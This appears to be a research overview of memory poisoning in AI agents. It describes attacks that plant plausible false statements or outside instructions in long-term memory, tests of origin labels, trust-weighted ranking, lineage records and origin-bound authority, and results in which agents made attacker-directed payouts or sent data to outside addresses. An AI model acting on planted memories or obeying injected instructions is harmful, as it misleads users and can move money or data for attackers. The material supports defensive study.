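A chatbot that finds a false article through a search may repeat its claim in one answer, but an agent with long-term memory can save the claim and use it months later, in conversations with people who never saw the article. Blocking the website at that point doesn't remove the claim from the agent's memory.

### How one false statement reaches many sessions

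*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) describes the usual design of such a memory. After each turn of a conversation, a language model decides what is worth remembering and saves it as a short note. An embedding model converts the note into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system converts it to a vector too, finds the notes with the most similar vectors, and gives them to the language model along with the question. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which UTrace also uses to compare directions.

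Some agents also search for records that share words with the query. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an agent that combines the results of both searches and saves its own work whenever a task appears to have succeeded. If a bad record influenced that work, the agent may later retrieve the saved work as a proven method.

Neither kind of search checks whether a note is true. In the earlier example, the moderators' AI agent noted a seller's claim that support staff had verified the account in March. When a moderator later asks whether the account is verified, the agent can retrieve that note because it closely resembles the question. The seller's one message keeps affecting answers until somebody deletes the note.

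### Labelling the channel

An origin label, assigned when an item enters the system, records the channel it came through, not whether it is true. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, explains how this works in Aegis, an open-source memory for agents. Messages from the user and the system's own configuration count as internal or privileged. Web pages, tool output and messages from other agents count as untrusted. A program can give its notes a lower trust level than its own but not a higher one.

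The seller's message would be labeled untrusted even if support staff really had verified the account. If a moderator misread a file and typed the wrong date, that note would still be labeled internal. The system can assign both labels easily because it doesn't need to know anything about the account, but this also means that a label can never prove a claim false.

Someone still has to decide how to label each channel. In the code from *Mapping OWASP ASI06 (memory poisoning) flows in a LangGraph email agent*, a post on a developers' forum, the programmer writes the word "untrusted" into the command that screens the item. If the item passes, a separate command saves it without the label. Other systems record more detail. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores which agent wrote each memory, which protocol it used, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change, so an investigator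 can find everything a compromised agent wrote.

Labels are most useful when each memory has its own. *AgentKernel* (2026) gives the example of a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. A single label would have to mark the whole session as untrusted because of the web page and secret because of the email, so the agent could hardly use any of it. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) reports that a free tool from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, sorts memories by class of source.

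### An attack with 360 plain sentences

Karunanidhi tested how much Aegis's labels help when someone fills its memory with false statements. He works for Quantify Labs, which makes Aegis, but most of his results are unfavourable to the product.

The questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 past chat sessions. Aegis stored every exchange as a separate memory, roughly 250 per question. For each question it retrieved the 15 highest-ranked memories, and a language model had to answer from those alone or decline. Aegis answered 86% of all 500 questions correctly, and 85% of the 120 chosen for the attack.

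For each of the 120 questions, a language model received the question and its true answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated a plausible false answer. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false exchanges said 15. None of the false exchanges contained instructions to the agent or hidden triggers. All 360 were labeled untrusted and together made up 1.2% of the stored memories, while the real conversations were labeled internal.

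Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A false exchange ranked first for every question, and false exchanges filled three of the 15 retrieved places (20%), so all three exchanges written for a question typically reached the model that answered it. The 1.2% figure matters little here, because an attacker who knows what people will ask needs to fill only a few places per question.

Studies of such attacks usually report how often the agent gives the attacker's answer. Karunanidhi instead counted correct answers, so his results also reflect the damage done when conflicting memories lead the agent to decline to answer. With 120 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 percentage points, far smaller than the fall in accuracy. He tested only one language model, and a more cautious or more credulous one might have given a different result.

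The attack was also weaker than a real one might be. The language model wrote each false exchange once, and nobody revised it after seeing what Aegis retrieved. But the attacker knew the exact questions. A seller could guess that moderators will ask whether an account is verified but might not foresee their other questions.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) tested poisoning on five other memory systems, also filled with about 50 LongMemEval sessions. Poisoning still worked, but it had less effect on every system than on an empty memory, because the false items had to compete with a larger number of genuine ones. Three of the five systems also became worse at recalling the genuine conversations. The attacks differed from Karunanidhi's, so this isn't a replication. Nobody appears to have replicated his work, although his code is public.

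### Why content screening refused none of them

Content screening means deciding whether to accept an item from its text or values alone. Aegis screens each memory in four stages before saving it. The first checks the format, the second looks for passwords and other sensitive data, and the third uses rules to detect hidden instructions, such as a demand to ignore earlier ones. In the optional fourth stage, a language model screens the memory. This screening rejected none of the 360 false exchanges.

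It had done much better against the attacks it was built for. With all four stages, it caught 83% of 250 instructions hidden in tool output and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing suspicious words. The paper's abstract pairs the 83% with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but that rate belongs to the version without the language model, which caught 62% of the hidden instructions. All of that version's detections came from the search for sensitive data, not from the rules about instructions. Two detectors based on an older kind of language model flagged 43% of the same harmless sentences.

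The sentences "You have 15 playlists" and "You have 20 playlists" differ only in the number. Without a record of how many playlists the user has, a screen has no basis for choosing between them. In terms of the likelihood ratio used earlier, the sentence is about as probable under drift as under manipulation, so reading it more carefully doesn't help. Karunanidhi argues that this applies to any screen that uses only the text. The argument is sound for ordinary personal facts. Some false statements can be detected from the text alone, such as a claim that a bicycle weighs 900 kilograms, but an attacker can avoid those.

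Comparing a new memory with older ones adds some information. Quantify Labs' product page for *Aegis Memory* advertises a function that finds memories with incompatible claims. It could detect a conflict between an older memory that the user has 20 playlists and a new one that the user has 15, but the user may have deleted five.

Other screens compare retrieved items with one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar documents and removes groups that look coordinated. This pattern becomes weak when there are only a few false documents, and honest sources that agree can also look coordinated. *MemForm* (2026) describes a harder case, where every memory is valid on its own but the selection misleads the agent. For example, if a moderator's agent remembered only a seller's satisfied customers, there would be no false memory to delete.

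A screen can also overrate false statements that are worded confidently. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) had a program rate how reliable statements sounded. False statements with phrases such as "confirmed" and "verified" scored 0.96 on average, while hedged ones scored 0.25. Singh wrote the confident statements himself, so the test shows only that an attacker who controls the wording can control such a score. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) gives each memory a trust score that falls with age. Singh classes that score as derived from content.

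Judging memories by their text can discard useful ones even when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik ran several defences on ordinary conversations and had a language model decide whether to trust each retrieved memory. The model saw neither the question nor the conversation the memory came from. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a sample of 50 dropped memories, only two had text that justified dropping them, and 26 of the other 48 were relevant to the question.

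The accuracy of the answers didn't measurably change, partly because other memories often contained enough information. Bhowmik also tested a rule that blocked anything not from the user. The benchmark doesn't record where its messages came from, so the rule treated every message as the user's and blocked none, and the test couldn't measure how such a rule affects accuracy.

A screen can also use both a memory's text and its origin. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes one that blocks claims from untrusted outside sources if it can't verify them. It would block the seller's claim about the verified account without needing evidence that the claim was false, so it would also block the claim if it were true.

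*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that a memory system that penalised entries from doubtful sources reduced one attack's success rate from above 60% to about 3%. The attack contained instructions, which the scoring also recognises, so the result is little evidence of how well the system handles false statements without instructions. Too large a penalty made the agent discard useful experience.

### The ranking formula

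Once a false memory is in the store, the remaining defence in Aegis is to rank it below trusted ones. Aegis calculates

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms,

where the weights w_s and w_t set the importance of similarity to the question and of the origin label. The other terms cover the memory's age, how useful it has been, and further details about its source. The trust value is 0 for untrusted memories, 0.5 for unknown ones, 0.7 for internal ones, 0.85 for privileged ones and 1 for those from the system itself.

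Suppose an untrusted and an internal memory are equal in the other terms. The internal one gains w_t × 0.7 from its label, so the untrusted one ranks higher only if

similarity advantage > (w_t × 0.7) / w_s.

(The sentence that introduces this inequality in the paper has it the wrong way round, but the paper's calculations are right.)

Quantify Labs shipped Aegis with a trust weight (w_t) of 0.15 and a similarity weight (w_s) of 0.60, so an untrusted memory could outrank a trusted one if its similarity score was more than 0.175 higher. The false exchanges reused the wording of the questions, so they scored 0.32 higher on similarity than the genuine evidence. Karunanidhi then tried w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45, which he calls the corrected weights. They raise the required advantage to 0.544.

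If the genuine memory has a similarity of 0.50 and the false one 0.82, the scores without the other terms are as follows.

| Weights | Genuine memory, internal | False memory, untrusted | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.405 | 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.492 | False |
| Corrected | 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.470 | 0.45 × 0.82 = 0.369 | Genuine |

The measured results agree with this calculation about which memory comes first.

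| Test | Accuracy | False memories among those retrieved | Questions with a false memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, labels ignored | 0.300 | 20% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 20% | 87% |
| Attack, corrected weights | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The shipped weights made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi says he chose them by intuition and should have done the calculation first. The corrected weights helped, but the agent still answered fewer than half the questions correctly. False memories almost never ranked first any more, but they still made up 8.8% of the retrieved memories, an average of 1.3 out of 15.

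False memories could still be retrieved because they only have to outrank the weakest of the 15 memories that would otherwise make the list. With the corrected weights, a false memory with a similarity of 0.82 still outranks any internal memory with a similarity below about 0.28. If fewer than 15 internal memories are closer to the question than that, the false memory is retrieved.

### When the untrusted memories are the useful ones

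In this first test, all the untrusted memories were false and all the internal ones were genuine, so the label perfectly separated false memories from genuine ones. Real channels carry a mixture of both, so Karunanidhi built two more sets of memories to find out how much this mattered.

In the first set, he marked another 18.7% of the memories as untrusted, choosing only genuine conversations that didn't contain the answer, so about 94% of the untrusted memories were now harmless. In the second set, he removed the false statements and marked the memories that contained the answer as untrusted.

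| Memories | Accuracy, labels ignored | Accuracy, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|
| False statements plus many harmless untrusted memories | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| No false statements, true evidence marked untrusted | 0.858 | 0.042 |

The rise to 0.700 shows that the label can help even when most of the memories it marks are harmless. Karunanidhi calls the figure an upper bound, because the weights also removed harmless memories that might have distracted the language model. There is some support for this, since accuracy on questions that combine several sessions fell from 0.742 to 0.613 when he let Aegis retrieve 50 memories instead of 15. But the harmless untrusted memories had filled only 6.6% of the places, and other memories filled the places they lost. Their removal may not fully explain why the same weights reached 0.700 here and only 0.475 in the first test.

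In the second set, no memory containing the answer reached the language model for any of the 120 questions. The cause is again the required advantage of 0.544. Genuine evidence with a similarity of 0.50 can't outrank any internal memory with a similarity above zero, however irrelevant. In 96% of cases the model declined to answer, which is safer than inventing something.

Karunanidhi therefore describes the corrected weights as a hard exclusion of untrusted memories. That description fits the genuine evidence, but the false statements still held 8.8% of the places in the first test. The formula seems to have excluded genuine evidence more thoroughly than false statements written to resemble the question. The two figures come from separate tests, so it would be worth measuring both in the same test.

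This evidence was an extreme case because every answer depended on an untrusted channel. If only a tenth of an agent's questions depended on one, Karunanidhi expects the agent would lose about a tenth of its answers. For example, the marketplace's agent might learn from a courier's tracking page that a parcel never arrived. If that page is untrusted and the moderators' notes only mention the same order, the notes would fill the list and the agent would say it doesn't know whether the parcel arrived. Someone who could get a channel marked untrusted could hide true information this way.

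He concludes that no trust weight works in this formula, at least with the similarities he measured. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because he tested only two pairs of weights. If w_t were 0.25 and w_s were 0.50, for example, the false statements would need an advantage of 0.35, slightly more than they had. He gives a good reason to expect trouble with such weights too. The advantage an attacker can gain is about as large as the ordinary differences between relevant and irrelevant memories, so a trust weight that cancels the attacker's advantage will tend to override those differences as well. But the size of those differences depends on the embedding model, and he used only one.

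### Other measurements of what distrust costs

Singh found a similar drawback with a different method. His memory system stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with every new statement. The update uses a reliability r, which cannot exceed the trust assigned to the statement's channel. With two possible values, a statement multiplies the odds of its claim by r / (1 − r). At r = 0.5 this factor is 1, so the statement changes nothing, however often someone repeats it. At r = 0.2 it is 0.25, so each repetition lowers the odds of the claim.

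In a simulation, 50 false statements from a channel with a trust level of 0.2 never displaced a belief based on four trusted statements. Memories that kept the latest or most frequent value replaced the belief every time. But the rule also resists true corrections from channels with low trust. When Singh sent such corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. The data were synthetic, he assigned the trust levels by hand, and the defence failed once a channel's trust level rose above about 0.55.

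*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) addresses the same problem for users' preferences. For example, an agent may find a note that a moderator who used to want detailed reports now wants short ones. The agent has to decide whether the moderator's needs have drifted or somebody planted the note.

They prove a limit for any rule that looks only at the channel and at how long ago something last confirmed the old preference:

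(share of false updates accepted) + (share of genuine updates rejected) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ measures how different false and genuine updates look in those two respects when the attacker imitates genuine ones as closely as possible. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never overlap. If δ is 0.2, a rule that accepts only 10% of false updates must reject at least 70% of genuine ones. An agent can avoid this limit by using other evidence, for example by asking the moderator.

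On a synthetic benchmark, a filter that accepted updates only from the user's own channel let 20.0% of poisoning attempts succeed and followed 74.1% of genuine updates. A memory that favoured recent information followed 85.7% of genuine updates but let 51.6% of attacks succeed. Hossain and colleagues' system, which learned to judge updates from the whole history, improved on the filter by letting only 11.5% of attacks succeed and following 83.5% of genuine updates. When an attacker adapted to each method, 24.7% of attacks succeeded against their system and 22.1% against the filter, a difference too small to be reliable.

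Excluding a whole class of sources can also do harm that an average quality score barely reflects. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested a program that writes research reports from web pages, a sixth of which came from forums and similar sites. Blocking those sites lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26. But the score mostly reflects how well the language model writes, so it would barely fall if the program missed a forum post with the only working solution to a problem.

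### A limit on the untrusted share

Karunanidhi suggests replacing the penalty with a limit on how many of the retrieved memories may be untrusted. A false memory could then take only a place open to untrusted memories, however similar it was to the question. He also wants some places reserved for untrusted memories, so that trusted ones can't push them out when they hold the only evidence. He had not built or tested this, and no independent test of it on agent memory seems to exist.

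His figures suggest the limit would have to be strict. The false exchanges filled three of 15 places, so a limit of 20% would have changed nothing. A limit of one place would have removed two of the three, but the one left may be enough to mislead the language model or make it decline to answer. With the corrected weights, an average of only 1.3 false memories remained per question, and accuracy was still 0.475.

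A strict limit would also remove genuine evidence. When Karunanidhi marked the genuine evidence as untrusted and ignored the labels, that evidence filled about half of the 15 places. A limit of one place would remove most of it. The agent might still answer a question about a single fact, but not one that requires adding up purchases from four emails.

If an attacker is targeting the same question, a false memory will probably take the place reserved for untrusted memories, because it is more similar to the question than the evidence is. The limit would therefore protect trusted evidence from a flood of false statements, but it would protect untrusted evidence only when there is no attack.

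Kloft and Laskov's bound, described earlier, shows why limiting an attacker's share of the data can work. If the attacker controls 5% of the data, a detector's average can move only a short distance. A language model doesn't average what it reads, so even a small share may still have a large effect on the answer.

The closest tested methods therefore also control how the pieces of text combine. They come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. If each of 15 passages forms its own group and three are false, the false passages can corrupt at most three of the 15 answers. With a suitable way of combining the answers, the method can sometimes guarantee that the final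 answer stays correct.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines groups of three texts drawn from eight. In its standard tests, one of the eight texts was false (20%, rounded down). Such methods work best when many documents repeat the truth. But a user may tell an agent something only once, and three false memories would then outvote the true one.

Any limit of this kind also depends on correct labels. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, users unknowingly pasted an attacker's sentence from a document into the conversation, so it arrived through the user's channel. With the channel filter on, 43.6% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 4.8% when the false text came directly from an outside source. A limit on untrusted memories wouldn't count the pasted sentence, or a note that lost its label when the agent rewrote it.

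## Keeping track of origin when an agent rewrites information

When an agent saves a summary of a web page, a system that labels items by channel may treat the summary as the agent's own note, although everything in it came from the page. A ranking that favours trusted memories would then favour the summary.

An agent can lose track of where information came from without anyone intending it. A summary leaves out most of its source and can easily drop a phrase such as "according to the seller's website". The same can happen when an agent translates a page or merges several notes into one.

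### One note from page to payment

Suppose the marketplace's agent is checking on a seller and reads on a web page that the seller's payouts now go to a new bank account. The agent saves a note with the account number. Six weeks later, a moderator asks the agent to release a payout the marketplace had withheld, and the agent finds the note.

| Step | What happens | Without lineage | With lineage |
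|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent opens the page | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Summarising | The agent writes down the new account number | No label | Untrusted, because the page was in the prompt |
| Storage | The memory saves the note | Internal | Untrusted, with a link to the page |
| Retrieval | The agent finds the note six weeks later | Internal | Untrusted |
| Action | The agent prepares a payout to the new account | The payout goes ahead | The system blocks the payout or asks the moderator to confirm it |

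Lineage is the record of which earlier items a new item was derived from, in this case a link from the note to the page. Like an origin label, the link doesn't show whether the account number is right.

The agent may later use the note in a weekly report, and then use that report in an overview of all sellers. Each new item needs its own link, because one missing link can make everything derived from that item look trusted.

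### Signed entries and derivation records

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a memory system that keeps such links and protects them against tampering. Their preprint, from May 2026, tests their own software. It works in four steps:

1. Each registered writer, such as the user or the agent, signs every entry it adds. The signature covers the text, the trust level and the list of earlier entries that went into the new one.
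2. The system adds a hash of the entry to a log that can only grow. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place, so nobody can quietly remove an inconvenient one.
3. When the agent retrieves an entry, the system checks the signature and the log. If either check fails, it drops the entry. Otherwise it puts the text into the prompt together with its trust level.
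4. Before a sensitive action, such as sending money or running code, a gate checks the trust levels of the memories that the action's parameters mention. If one of them is untrusted or has an untrusted ancestor, the gate can refuse the action, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace the doubtful value with one from a trusted source.

Signatures alone would not stop the payout. The agent really did write the note, so its signature is valid.

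The derivation record gives each parent of an entry a weight w between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the new text. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted entries to 3 for outside content, so a higher number means less trust. A new entry gets

level = highest level among the parents with w > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. If no parent's weight exceeds τ, the level is 0.

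Suppose the payout note has two parents: the web page, at level 3, and a moderator's earlier note about the seller, at level 0. With τ at 0.3 and a weight of 0.5 for the page, the payout note gets level 3. If the page's weight is 0.2, the payout note counts as trusted, even though the account number came from the page.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists along a chain of any length if every weight in the chain exceeds τ. The protection therefore depends on how the system sets the weights. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent retrieved just before writing an entry. This keeps every link the system could observe, but it also marks entries as untrusted when they used nothing from the untrusted item.

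Another method uses a second language model to estimate each parent's influence. It should mark fewer harmless notes, but the estimates may fall as a claim passes through successive rewrites. Ouyang and Hou calculated that if the weight began at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each further rewrite, the first five weights would be 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the label remains through four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. An operator who expects long chains needs a lower threshold, which also marks more harmless notes.

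Neither method can give a weight to a parent that the system never recorded. If the agent writes a note and the system has no record of what the agent had just read, the note has no parents and counts as trusted. A stricter setting refuses any sensitive action that depends on such a note. In the paper's analysis, this setting would also block the action in a harmless case where a user had saved an instruction directly.

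### What the MemLineage tests measured

Ouyang and Hou modelled three ways for a harmful instruction to reach an agent's memory. In the first, an outsider without a registered key writes the entry. In the second, the entry arrives through a legitimate route and receives the agent's own signature. In the third, as in the payout note case, the agent reads outside content and rewrites it. The table gives the share of attacks that led to the harmful action.

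| Defence | Unregistered writer | Signed by the agent | Rewritten by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Signatures only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MemLineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test is deterministic because a script stands in for the language model and the attack texts never change, so every result is 0% or 100%. Ouyang and Hou repeated it 1,000 times and got identical output, so others should be able to reproduce the table exactly. The results show that the software applies its rule correctly in three prepared cases. They don't show how often a real agent would follow a planted instruction, or whether an attacker who knew the threshold could get below it. The test also uses the simplest weights, under which a recorded link never weakens.

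Of the three configurations in the table, only MemLineage stops all three attacks. The paper's abstract describes it as the only configuration in this test that does so, but the paper also tests two cruder rules on the same attacks, and both stop all three. One withholds stored memories from the agent, and the other refuses every sensitive action while untrusted text is in the prompt. MemLineage's advantage over these rules is that it lets the agent do more.

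In a smaller experiment with live models, the agent summarised an outside document in one session and could act on the summary in a later one. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model took it in the same number of trials. Because the samples are small, the true rates with MemLineage could be as high as 16% and 28% respectively. Another model, GPT-5.2, never attempted the action under any defence.

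The cryptography adds little delay. Writing an entry took a median of 0.21 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took 0.72 milliseconds, whereas a call to a large language model typically takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. These figures leave out the second language model, which would add a model call to every write.

### Binding authority to origin

In the June preprint *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) argues that a defence shouldn't depend on anything that rewriting can change. This rules out relying on an item's text or on derivation links that rewriting can break. Louck proposes origin-bound authority, where authority means permission to cause a consequential action such as a payment or a change of settings. When an item enters memory, a monitor outside the language model assigns the item's authority based only on the channel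 it came through, and keeps that authority in a separate record.

Only content from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action. Outside content is untrusted, and so is anything derived from it, however it was processed. For example, if the agent runs the web page through the marketplace's own translation program, the output is still untrusted, because even an accurate translation would reproduce a false account number.

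An item's authority can rise in two ways:

- At least two independent trusted sources confirm the value that matters, here the account number. Ten web pages with the same number don't count, because none of them is trusted.
- The user authorises the particular action. The authorisation covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works only once. If the account number changes afterwards, the authorisation no longer applies.

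Sources count as independent if they have separate identities, different administrators and no shared supplier of data. The marketplace's seller register and the bank would qualify unless the register copies its account numbers from the bank. Louck tested this requirement with three models by letting an attacker control some of the trusted sources. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled only one source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent sources. When the two sources belonged to the same provider, 67% of attacks succeeded against a monitor that only counted sources, and none succeeded against a monitor that checked whether the sources were connected.

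### What the proof covers

Louck checked the design with TLC, a program that works through every state that a small model of a system can reach. The model has three memory items, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted sources. A forbidden action is one that rests on outside content whose authority nobody has properly raised. The check supports three claims:

- If permission depends on an item's text, or on a link that rewriting can change, some sequence of steps leads to a forbidden action.
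- If the system doesn't record origin when an item enters, some sequence also leads to one.
- If authority follows origin and can rise only in the two permitted ways, none of the 3,270 reachable states contains a forbidden action.

A further check showed that no single step can break the safety condition, even from states the model never reaches. Louck then argues by hand that the same holds for any number of items and sessions, but acknowledges that this argument has not gone through a proof checker.

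The claim about unrecorded origin applies only to this design, which fails without the record. A different design might not need one.

For an agent that rewrites information, the proof's most important assumption is that a rewritten note keeps the origin of its source. In the model, paraphrasing changes an item's text and its link but not its recorded origin. A real monitor first has to work out which sources went into the note, the same problem that MemLineage's weights are meant to solve. It can treat everything in the prompt as a source, but then it marks many notes as untrusted even though they took nothing from the untrusted source.

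In Louck's comparison with MemLineage, which covered three models, a defence of that type let through 78% of attacks in which the agent had summarised the harmful content. Louck assumes that summarising breaks the link to the source and that the defence then treats the summary as trusted. MemLineage with its simplest weights would keep the link as long as the system had recorded what the agent read, so the 78% probably doesn't apply there.

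Several other conditions lie outside the proof:

- The labels have to be right when items enter. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the monitor will label its output as trusted.
- The monitor has to know which stored value ended up in the action. One of Louck's studies used text matching for this, and an attacker could evade it by writing the value differently. An agent might also assemble an account number from fragments in several notes.
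- The guarantee covers actions, not answers. If a moderator asks which account the seller uses, the agent may still give the number from the web page, and the moderator may type it into the payment form. Louck's design shows the origin next to such information but doesn't withhold it, and untrusted memories still often biased answers in the tests.

Louck also ran the system with eight language models. Without a defence, the agents carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that obscured the content's origin through summarising, a trusted tool or repetition. With origin-bound authority, both figures were 0%. This mainly shows that the software follows its rule for refusing such actions, since the test supplied correct labels.

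A test with Mem0, a memory program that rewrites what it stores, is more informative about rewriting. The monitor kept the labels in a separate record, so they stayed intact when Mem0 changed the text. The defence reduced attack success from 50% to 0%, with 96 trials in each condition, and the agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions with or without it. The experiment covered only two attack scenarios, and Louck was again testing his own system.

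### How much becomes unusable

If every derived item keeps the label of its least trusted ancestor, untrusted labels can spread quickly. Suppose 5% of an agent's memories are untrusted and the agent writes each summary from ten memories chosen at random. The share of summaries with at least one untrusted parent is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the agent then writes overviews from ten summaries each, about 99% of the overviews inherit the label. The label would probably spread more slowly with real agents, because they don't choose memories at random, and untrusted memories on the same subject would tend to end up in the same summaries. But an agent that keeps summarising its own summaries would still end up with few trusted memories.

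How much a label hinders the agent depends on how the system uses it. If the system ranks labeled memories lower, the agent can lose true information altogether, as it did in Karunanidhi's test with evidence from an untrusted channel. MemLineage and Louck's design leave marked notes readable and restrict only actions. In two of Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, the agent could still use outside documents, or summaries of them, to answer harmless questions.

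The number of legitimate actions a system blocks depends on how precisely it applies the origin label. Ouyang and Hou compared two rules on 13 legitimate actions involving payments, emails, files and requests to other programs, all with both trusted and untrusted information in the prompt. A rule that refused every sensitive action with untrusted text in the prompt allowed none of the 13. A rule that checked where each parameter came from allowed nine and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

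Under the parameter rule, the agent could release the seller's payout if the account number came from the marketplace's register, even if the web page was in the prompt. If the agent had used the number from the page, the system could replace it with the one in the register. If the register had no number, the system would refuse. Ouyang and Hou wrote the 13 cases themselves, so nine out of 13 is not an estimate of what a business would keep.

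Checking an action's parameters can miss a false memory that supplies the reason for the action but none of its values. Suppose a buyer falsely reports that a parcel never arrived, and the agent saves this as a note. If the agent then issues a refund based on the note, the account and amount would be correct because both come from trusted records, even though the marketplace owed the buyer nothing.

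Louck tested the defence with and without its two ways of raising an item's authority. With them, agents completed 96% of legitimate tasks, the same share as with no defence. Without them, agents completed 77%. Attack success was 0% in both tests.

However, the full system always asked the user when an untrusted source supplied the value for a legitimate action and two trusted sources didn't confirm it. Louck leaves open how often routine work has two independent trusted sources. If they are often missing, moderators will have to confirm many harmless actions and may start approving requests without reading them.

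In Louck's tests with three models, a defence that tracked lineage and refused whenever it was unclear blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin. It still let through 74% of attacks in which a trusted tool had passed on outside content, because the link to the tool looked sound.

### Searching activity logs for poisoned memories

An operator whose memory system keeps no lineage might look for attacks in the agent's activity log, which records its tool calls in order. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied attacks in which a planted memory tells the agent to send information to an outside address. If the address exists only in memory, and the agent can read its memory only through a logged tool, it has to use that tool before it can send anything there. The log of a successful attack then shows a memory lookup followed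 by an outgoing message or shared document.

This pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks that met these conditions, across 87 different scenarios. Leong had planned to show that exceptions make up at most 10% of such attacks. No planned group of tests contained an exception, but each had too few different scenarios to establish this limit on its own.

Harmless work produces the same signature. An agent that sends a report to a colleague may first look up the colleague's address in its memory. In 4,160 runs with 13 models, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless cases matched the signature. If 1% of cases are attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms are correct, which means at least about 25 false alarms for every attack found.

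Checking the recipient as well didn't solve the problem. In one test, a rule that flagged messages to outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate business emails sent to them. A rule that required both the lookup and an outside address still flagged 45%.

Leong also trained a classifier on features of the log, and it reached a ROC AUC of 0.99. But the training data contained only sessions with a planted memory, so the classifier learned to separate successful attacks from failed ones, not attacks from ordinary work. The 2,520 sessions also produced only 22 different combinations of features, and a simple table of the usual outcome for each combination did just as well as the classifier.

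An earlier version of the paper presented the signature as a deployable detector. The revised version withdraws this claim, along with the advice to use the signature as a first filter before checking recipients. It also withdraws results on newer models, because none of the released code or data could reproduce them.

### What logging retrieval adds

In many systems, the surrounding software inserts memories into the prompt, so the agent never calls a memory tool. A log of only the agent's tool calls therefore doesn't record the insertion. In Leong's tests, between 50% and 82% of attacks by this route succeeded without a logged retrieval of the planted content.

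Leong first interpreted the missing lookups as a choice by the agents, which already had the address in their prompt, but a follow-up with two models contradicted this. When the address was in both the prompt and the memory, each model retrieved it from memory in all 108 of its trials, although for one model it wasn't always clear from the log whether the result arrived before the agent drafted its message. When the memory didn't contain the address, neither model retrieved it in any trial. The way developers connect the memory to the agent therefore mainly determines what can be learned from the log.

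Developers can close this gap by logging every retrieval, including those the surrounding software makes. An investigator could then see that stored information reached the agent before a payment, even if the agent never asked for it. OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what programs do, already has separate event types for retrieval and memory operations.

A list of events still doesn't show which memory influenced the agent. In one of Leong's experiments, the attacker's address reached the agents through the prompt, but in 12 of 40 successful attacks the agent also looked up harmless facts before sending. An investigator who knew only the order of events might blame those facts.

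The log therefore needs to identify each retrieved entry and record the values in the final action. Even then, an investigator has to separate what influenced the action from what justified it. The web page's account number, for example, may have caused the payout without being good evidence of where the money should go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, makes this distinction central.

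With entry identifiers and lineage together, the marketplace could trace a wrong payout to the note and from there to the web page. It could then find every other note derived from that page and every action that followed. An unnecessary link does less harm in an investigation than in a gate, because it takes up a few minutes of an investigator's time rather than possibly blocking a legitimate payment.

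The records are useful only if an attacker can't alter them. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, 17 of them preprints without peer review, and found little reporting of logs protected against tampering. MemLineage and Louck's design both include such a log. When Louck removed it, attack success and the share of completed tasks didn't change, because the log is used for later investigation, not for blocking actions.
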